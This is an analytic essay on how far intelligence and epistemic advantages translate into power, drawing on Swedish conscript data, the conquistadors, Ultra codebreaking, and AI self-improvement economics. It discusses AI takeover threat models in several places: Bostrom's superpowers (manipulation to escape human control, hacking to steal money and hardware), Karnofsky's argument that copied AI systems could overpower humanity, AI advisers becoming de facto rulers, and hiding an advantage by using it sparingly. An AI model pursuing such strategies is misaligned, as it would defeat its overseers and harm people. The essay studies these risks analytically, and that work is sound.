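François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, set out the sceptical case in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. It opens with I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build an even better one, and so on. According to the summary Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet replies that our surroundings currently limit our intelligence more than our brains do, and that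 most human intelligence is in our civilisation. *Richard Carrier on the Singularity* quotes the blunter claim that people ten times smarter than Carrier produce no more revolutionary science or technology.

The Swedish army tests that Barak and Edelman cited provide unusually good data on this question because nearly every man took them at about 18. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) linked the results for 1.3 million men to their later careers. About 26,000 of the men became chief executives. The army tested each man's reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding, and a psychologist interviewed him and rated qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

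The median head of a large company (one with assets of more than $1.3 billion) had a higher test score than 83% of men, had a higher interview rating than 92%, and was taller than 74%. Adams and colleagues combined the three traits, giving most weight to the interview because it best predicted who became a chief executive. The median large-company head was in the top 5% on this combined measure, so a man in the top 5% was about 19 times as likely as other men to run a large company. Yet for every large-company head, more than 100 lower-level managers had traits at least as good as the median head's. The traits also explained only about a tenth of the large-company heads' extra pay.

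In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues used the same army records to study Swedish politicians. The table gives men's average scores on the army's nine-point scales. The leadership score comes from the interview.

| Group | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| All men | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Council candidates who lost | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Elected councillors | 6.0 | 5.9 |
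| Mayors | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| Members of parliament | 6.7 | 6.8 |

Dal Bó and colleagues found that mayors' cognitive scores were 0.68 standard deviations above the average, and those of members of parliament were 0.84 above. Family background explains only part of this, since elected politicians outscored their own siblings by 70% as much as they outscored the population. Academic economists and political scientists had higher cognitive scores than the politicians, but some of the lowest leadership scores of all the groups compared.

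These results partly support the sceptics. Ability improves a man's chances of gaining power, but personality matters more, and most able men never become powerful. A leader also doesn't need to be the cleverest person available, because a mayor can hire an economist. However, the army measured how well men reasoned at 18, so its tests didn't measure the epistemic advantages they gained later, such as what the head of a company knows about its products and debts that outsiders don't.

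### Small differences and large ones

The Swedish data are of little use for studying exceptional intelligence, even in people. The top cognitive score covers the best 4% of men, so the best mathematician in Sweden gets the same score as someone who barely reached it. About 17% of large-company heads were in this group, so most weren't geniuses. But these figures don't show whether a genius is more likely to run a company than someone who is merely very bright.

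A large gap may also have effects that small differences don't reveal. Most people can repeat between five and nine digits after hearing them once. A merchant who could remember nine probably earned little more than one who could remember five, but written ledgers, which can store millions of digits, let merchants run businesses far too complex for anyone to keep in their head. Similarly, even the cleverest politician has one body and 24 hours a day, whereas a company can run thousands of copies of an AI model at once.

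The gap in intelligence between people and chimpanzees is much larger than the gaps among people, and people have overwhelming power over chimpanzees. But an unarmed person alone in a forest does not have that power. Human power depends on tools, cooperation and accumulated knowledge, which fits Chollet's point that much of our intelligence is outside our brains. This offers little reassurance about AI, because language models learn from a large part of what people have written down.

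In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017), Yudkowsky treats the general question as how a system's power grows with more resources and further improvement. Data on Swedish conscripts can't show this, because nobody could give a conscript a brain ten times larger and observe the effect.

It is just as risky to assume that a system with a very high test score would be powerful. An AI system might outscore every Swede on the army's test and still be unable to run a town. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects the idea that all minds fit on a single scale, and warns that an excellent IQ score doesn't show that a system has broad abilities.

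Chollet has since compared improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, in a post that Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Once the ball is nearly spherical, further improvements make little difference. As with the limits on prediction, this would restrict AI's advantage only if people were already near the maximum. Even then, an AI that was only as intelligent as people could have better records or work faster.

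### A few hundred conquistadors

In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he and his allies captured Tenochtitlan, the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage at their first meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers.

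In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a small force with modest advantages can sometimes conquer a far larger society. He thinks better technology was only part of the reason the three men succeeded. Steel armour, horses and guns helped in the Americas, but Afonso sometimes fought enemies who had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it, and left, even though they would have known the country much better than Cortés did.

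Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors also had better strategy and diplomacy, learned from experience. The Portuguese had spent more than a century capturing ports and building forts around Africa, and Pizarro could copy Cortés's trick of kidnapping an emperor. Their opponents had no such experience and misjudged what the newcomers would dare to do. This gave the conquerors an epistemic advantage, but a narrow one, since Cortés had heard only rumours of the Aztec empire before he set out to conquer it.

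Historians such as Matthew Restall put more weight on disease and local allies. For the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so Spaniards made up about 1% of his force. Many of these allies had their own reasons to fight, including resentment of Aztec rule. They mistakenly trusted the Spaniards, who later broke their treaties and took control of the whole region.

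Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, argued that European diseases were the main cause of the conquests in the Americas. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths led to a civil war. Barnett added that Europeans couldn't conquer African societies, whose people had immunity to these diseases, until the late 19th century.

Kokotajlo replied that Afonso had no help from disease, and that the Spaniards would have been vastly outnumbered even if nine-tenths of the population had died. Barnett answered that when a society loses nine-tenths of its people, its chain of command collapses, so it loses far more than nine-tenths of its strength. He also pointed out that Afonso mostly took trading ports, not whole civilisations. Kokotajlo added the caveat that such conquests happen in times of chaos, but withdrew it after reading three long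 history books. He said in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his overall opinion hadn't changed.

The order of events in Mexico gives each side some support. Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and won important allies before smallpox reached the Aztecs. But he had also been forced out of the capital with heavy losses, and he captured it only after the epidemic.

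The evidence for the conquerors' cunning is also weaker than it looks, because much of it comes from the conquerors. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish accounts presented the conquest as a just war and the local people as childlike. The writers of these accounts probably exaggerated how easily the Spaniards outwitted their opponents, too. Kokotajlo also found Afonso by looking for a third successful conqueror, and a search like that misses failed expeditions.

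### Reading Enigma messages

In the Second World War, the Allies gained an advantage that was almost entirely informational. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England read many of the messages that Germany encrypted with its Enigma machines. The intelligence from Enigma and other important enemy codes was called Ultra.

*The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992) describes how the value of Ultra intelligence depended on what the Allies could do with it. The codebreakers read many German messages during the Norwegian campaign of 1940, but Britain had no secure way of getting them to its commanders in time. In May 1941 the defenders of Crete knew the full German plan of attack beforehand and still lost the island, though they inflicted very heavy losses. At El Alamein in October 1942, Hinsley thinks Ultra mattered less than Britain's advantage of about five to one in tanks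 and aircraft. It mattered much more in Normandy in 1944, where the margins were so tight that he thinks the landings would have been impracticable or would have failed without it. These battles suggest that information is most valuable to a side that is strong enough to use it but not so strong that it would win without it.

In late 1941, decrypted messages about shipping in the Mediterranean helped the British sink up to half of the supply ships sailing to the German and Italian forces in North Africa. Germany then sent more aircraft and neutralised the British base on Malta. The codebreakers could still read the shipping messages, but the British could do little with them until they had resupplied Malta in the summer of 1942.

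In the Atlantic, the British could use Ultra without fighting, by steering convoys away from German submarines (U-boats). U-boats sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to June 1941, but 120,000 tons a month in the second half of the year. Oehlen (2025), in *Enigma*, compared decrypted messages with records of losses and found that sinkings fell by 80% in the days after U-boats reported their positions.

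By March 1943, however, there were too many U-boats for convoys to avoid. Keegan (2007), in *The Battle of the Atlantic*, notes that the British were often reading Enigma messages in real time during the great convoy battles of early 1943. The Allies then needed long-range aircraft, better radar and more escort ships to defeat the U-boats.

The Germans were reading Allied messages too. The US Navy's Operations Evaluation Group estimated in *Effect on U-Boat Performance of Intelligence Obtained from Decryption of Allied Communications* (1954) that this doubled the rate at which U-boats found convoys and probably led to more than 60 extra sinkings.

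### Keeping the secret

The Germans could have changed their codes if they had realised the Allies were reading them, so the advantage lasted only while it stayed hidden. Every convoy that avoided a group of U-boats was a possible clue. Oehlen describes this as a trade-off between using information now and keeping its source for later.

Suppose that acting on every decrypted message saves ten ships a month but gives the enemy a 10% chance each month of discovering the secret. Acting on half of them saves five ships a month and lowers that chance to 2%. If the war goes on indefinitely, full use saves 100 ships on average and cautious use saves 250. If the war ends after a year, full use is better, saving about 72 ships compared with 54. A party that expects to need its advantage for years therefore has reason to use it sparingly, and its opponents may see little sign of that advantage.

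Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, suspected a leak, but according to Weapons and Warfare, he wrote in his war diary that the Allies were probably finding his submarines mainly with airborne radar. His doubts returned after German codebreakers read an Allied report of 27 April 1943 that placed five U-boats within 150 miles of a point in the Atlantic. Radar gave him a plausible explanation for his losses, which helped protect the secret.

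*This Week's Book Review*, which covers a book by Alan Turing's nephew Dermot, reports that the Germans' coded messages never named Coventry as the target. It concludes that the popular story that the British government let the Germans bomb the city to avoid revealing that it could read their messages is a myth.

### How much it shortened the war

Hinsley, who had worked at Bletchley Park, thought the Allies would have won without Ultra, but might have had to delay the invasion of France from 1944 to 1946. John Ferris, the authorised historian of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, gives it less credit. In the BBC's *Bletchley Park's contribution to WW2 'over-rated'*, he says Bletchley "is not the war winner that a lot of Brits think it is". In an interview on MyJoyOnline, he said that intelligence can't win a war without force, and that Ultra probably made victory easier and quicker, rather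 than shortening the war by two years. Bell (2001), in *Decoding History*, says historians often inflated Ultra's importance after its existence became widely known in 1974.

The estimates differ partly because nobody knows what would have happened without Ultra. Hinsley admits that he can't say whether the Soviet Union would have defeated Germany alone, or what the Allies would have done with the atomic bomb. If they had used it against Germany in 1945, losing Ultra might have prolonged the war by only a few months. Several things also changed at once. Bletchley couldn't read the main U-boat code for most of 1942, and Allied losses were very high that summer. But the Naval Historical Society of Australia points out that the Germans were reading British naval codes at the time. The U-boats had also moved to the American coast, so we can't tell from the losses how many ships Ultra would have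 saved.

### From these cases to AI

By early 1944 Bletchley Park had nearly 7,000 staff, according to History Today's *The Enigma of Ultra*. Some of them knew more about German plans than most Allied generals, but this gave them no power over Britain. They passed their knowledge to commanders who had ships and aircraft. Cortés, by contrast, commanded his own soldiers and used them for his own ends. When the Spanish governor sent a larger force to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors.

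An AI system that only advises its owners is more like Bletchley Park, while one that had its own aims and could hire people, move money and make alliances would be more like Cortés. Kokotajlo suggests that a takeover could begin as a conflict between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers, and that these advisers could become the real rulers by the time their side wins. History shows that a better-informed party can gain power this way, but it doesn't show whether a particular AI system would have the aims or the access to try.

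These cases also don't show how quickly an AI system could turn a given lead in knowledge into power. To calculate that, someone would have to measure the lead and separate its effects from those of weapons, allies and luck. Nobody knows how much better Cortés understood diplomacy than his opponents did, or how he would have fared without smallpox. Even similar advantages worked at very different speeds, since Cortés took Tenochtitlan in two years but the Spaniards needed about 40 to secure Peru. An AI system's speed would also depend on factors that didn't affect the conquistadors, such as how many copies of itself it could run and whether its owners could switch it off.

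## Arguments over which advantages matter most

Historians disagree about which of Cortés's advantages won him Mexico. Writers on AI have a similar disagreement about which advantages could make an AI system powerful, but they have to predict the answer.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave one of the best-known lists of these advantages in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online summary of one chapter, he names six "superpowers" that might help an AI system take control of the world. Intelligence amplification would let it improve its own abilities, and strategizing would help it reach distant goals and overcome opposition. It could use social manipulation to win support or escape human control, and hacking to steal money and hardware. Technology research could give it weapons and surveillance, and economic productivity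 would earn it the money to pay for the rest.

Bostrom measures these skills against those of other agents nearby. If every bank and government had an equally good hacking system, none of them would have a hacking superpower.

A system wouldn't need all six at the start, because it could use one skill to gain others. A system that was very good at AI research could give itself the social skills it lacked. A persuasive system could talk engineers into improving it, and one that could earn or steal money could pay them to. AI research is the most direct of these routes, which is the main reason for ranking intelligence amplification first.

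It may not lead to all the other skills equally easily, though. Hacking is much easier to practise than running a country, so a system might become a superb hacker but remain a mediocre strategist.

Bostrom's list of superpowers covers what a system could use to take control, but leaves out authority that people hand over willingly. A system that schedules a hospital's operations better than the staff do may gain such authority without having any of the superpowers.

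### Numbers without superior insight

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems wouldn't need to be superintelligent to overpower humanity. Roughly human skills would be enough if the systems were trying to do it and were about as numerous as humans. In his overview *Cold Takes on AI*, he singles out the ability to make copies quickly as crucial.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives figures in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that help to test this. He expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could also run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. One million copies running around the clock at ten times human speed would do as much work as 42 million people working 40 hours a week. Five million copies at 100 times human speed would match about two billion people. Karnofsky's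 condition therefore holds only near the top of Amodei's range, although the equivalent of 42 million workers would still be formidable.

Copies of one model also share its misconceptions, and they would often have to wait for an experiment or somebody's reply. But OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which used about 10,000 agents, suggests that many agents can achieve a lot on a problem they can divide up.

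If Karnofsky is right, a population of AI systems could become powerful even if no single system understood anything better than a human expert does. The number of chips would then matter more than the quality of a model's insights. For now, people own the chips and can switch them off, so his argument also depends on the systems sharing an aim and getting enough access to pursue it.

### What limits the returns to intelligence

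Amodei assumes much more capable systems than Karnofsky's argument requires. He imagines a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies, and asks how much its intelligence would help with a given task and how soon. He expects extra intelligence to help less once something else is in short supply, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He lists five things that could be in short supply.

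The outside world may be too slow for an AI to use all its intelligence. Cells grow at their own pace, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Data may also be missing, as in particle physics, where there are plenty of theories but Amodei doubts that even superintelligent physicists could choose among them without results from a bigger accelerator. Some systems, such as three bodies orbiting one another chaotically, are too complex to predict. People impose limits too, such as clinical trial rules and public opposition to nuclear power. The laws of physics also restrict how many transistors fit on a chip.

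Suppose a new drug takes two years of thinking and eight years of experiments and trials. An AI system that did all the thinking instantly would cut the total from ten years to eight. Speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part takes, a limit programmers know as Amdahl's law.

Amodei thinks intelligence will gradually find ways around many of these limits. A system might invent a laboratory test that replaces a slow animal experiment, or help design the bigger accelerator. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. One of his examples is the gene-editing method CRISPR. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize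 it could edit genes. He adds that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck.

This evidence is suggestive but not strong. CRISPR looks like a missed opportunity because it worked, and nobody counts the equally promising ideas that would have led nowhere. Scientists who make one great discovery also get more money and better students, which helps them make another.

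Amodei's limits, like the slow tests in Luuk's simulations, would slow the development of new drugs and materials more than hacking. Because his essay is about the benefits of AI, he assumes the system respects laws and avoids harming people, and he says a system with other aims is a different problem. An owner who ignored clinical trial rules would get results sooner, so human constraints may be least effective against the people who most want power.

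### Using AI to improve AI

Amodei expects AI systems to help build better ones, but he thinks this will matter less than many people imagine because the new systems will face the same limits. Others think this ability could multiply all of AI's other advantages. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying code snippets from chatbots to using agents that can write whole files.

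In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, "leads", the AI can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that no area Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

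*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) had called for data of this kind, because benchmarks may not show how much research companies have automated. But other companies can't easily check or match the figure. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. If the tasks Claude leads weren't what delayed new models, handing them to Claude won't make new models arrive much sooner. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic already has this problem, because people can't keep up with the code they now have to review.

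Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR calculates that coding agents must therefore have more than doubled researchers' total effective output. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the older code, which may not be true of code written by AI. He says others at METR disagree with him.

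### How strong the feedback would have to be

Even if researchers get twice as much done, AI progress may not go twice as fast. It might also speed up once and then hold that pace. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore ask when progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or training hardware.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Algorithmic efficiency is their term for how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. They estimate that doubling this efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If the better model doubles the company's research effort, the next doubling of efficiency takes as long as the last. Progress accelerates if research effort more than doubles and slows if it grows by less.

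In symbols, progress accelerates by itself if

6.5 × r × x > 1,

where x is the proportional gain in research effort from one more index point, and r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, so r is 1 and x has to be at least 0.15. Each point must therefore add about 15% to research effort.

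They compare this with a rough estimate of the actual gain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive, which is a gain of 9% per point if spread evenly over the 16 points. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have needed to become more than nine times as productive.

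The true gain may be much smaller. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated it, and researchers also need computers to run experiments. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If research effort depends on each input in proportion to its share of the cost, as they assume, making researchers four times as productive raises research effort by only 59%, or about 3% per point.

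Other changes to the calculation have the opposite effect. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below their estimate of a 9% gain per point. Averaging over 16 points may also hide a recent rise in the gain per point. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those points added about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain per point has been increasing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

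The calculation is therefore more useful for deciding what companies should measure than for determining which side of the threshold they are on. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that the public evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that progress could speed up substantially before AI research is fully automated. People who wait for Anthropic's index to show full autonomy might then wait too long.

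An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, and further improvements to the cheaper process can save at most another $500,000. Cunningham and colleagues expect brief accelerations like this because they think AI will help with some parts of the work more than others.

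They also think acceleration is more likely at first in a few skills, such as programming and mathematics, where computers can check the results. Improvements there might make a system much better at finding software flaws without making it better at long-range forecasting or running a company. Political opposition could also slow progress. Local protests, which required no knowledge of algorithms, ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

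### Six advantages compared

The table compares six forms of epistemic advantage. The entries are rough judgements, and the one on whether self-improvement compounds is the least certain.

| Advantage | How directly does it become power? | How fast? | Can rivals copy it? | Does it survive disclosure? | Does it compound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Someone has to take the bet or act on the forecast | Weeks or months, as events happen | Yes, cheaply | A single forecast doesn't; the skill does | Yes, until the owner runs out of mispriced bets |
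| Persuasion | Directly, if people listen and then act | Minutes, but most of the effect fades within months | Largely | Partly; people who catch it misleading them grow wary | Only if it wins lasting supporters or money |
| Software flaws | Directly, without the victim's consent | Hours or days | Often within months | Only on computers without the patch | Yes, when one break-in exposes the way to another |
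| Science | Through a product, process or weapon | Days in mathematics, years in medicine | Easily if published, slowly if secret | A patent or a lead in finding the next result can | Yes, when one finding makes the next easier |
| Self-improvement | Indirectly, through the other forms | Months for each new model | Partly; rivals also need chips | Partly; publishing a method doesn't provide the chips | Perhaps more than any other |
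| Delegated authority | It is already power | Usually years | Yes, if users can easily switch systems | Usually, since people know they have delegated | Yes, as people lose the skills to take decisions back |

No form of advantage ranks highest on every measure. Exploiting a software flaw is quick and needs nobody's permission, but a patch can end the advantage overnight. Authority that people delegate to an AI takes much longer to build but is much harder to reverse.

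### Which assumptions produce which ranking

Which advantage matters most depends partly on whether the AI system needs people's consent. Someone who expects a system to act against its owners' wishes has reason to rank the ability to exploit software flaws first, because an attack, unlike a bet, doesn't need the other side's agreement. Someone who expects systems to do roughly what their owners ask should worry more about delegated authority, which can grow without any hostile plan. The kind of system also matters, since one that only answers questions can persuade and advise but can't break into anything unless someone gives it tools.

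The rankings also depend on how long a lead lasts. If every lead were as short as the four to seven months that AISI estimated in cyber tests, an owner would gain most from advantages it could use immediately, such as finding software flaws or mispriced bets, while a new drug would take too long to develop. If a company could stay ahead for ten years, science would rank much higher. An owner can sometimes extend a short lead, for instance by spending trading profits on chips that its rivals then can't buy.

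Self-improvement matters most only if its feedback is strong enough, in which case it makes every other lead more valuable. Suppose two companies are three months apart and each gains one index point a month, so the leader is three points ahead. If both start gaining five points a month, the lead grows to 15 points, although the rival is still only three months behind. Cunningham and colleagues warn that, for this kind of reason, small differences in technical skill between model providers could lead to large differences in power. If the feedback is weak, AI research is one useful skill among several, as Amodei expected in 2024.

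Doubts about long-range prediction also change the ranking. If Barak and Edelman are right that superior skill adds little to multi-year plans, strategizing, in Bostrom's sense, belongs near the bottom of the list, and a company gains less by letting an AI system set its direction. Hacking and short-term trading would keep their ranks because they rarely require long-range prediction.

Karnofsky's argument focuses on quantities rather than skills. The Decoder describes a future that Anthropic considers possible, in which AI lets a company of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 while people still choose its direction. Such a company could become very powerful even if its AI systems understood nothing that its rivals' experts didn't. It would still have to buy or rent enough chips, so chipmakers and the governments that control chip exports would have some power over it.
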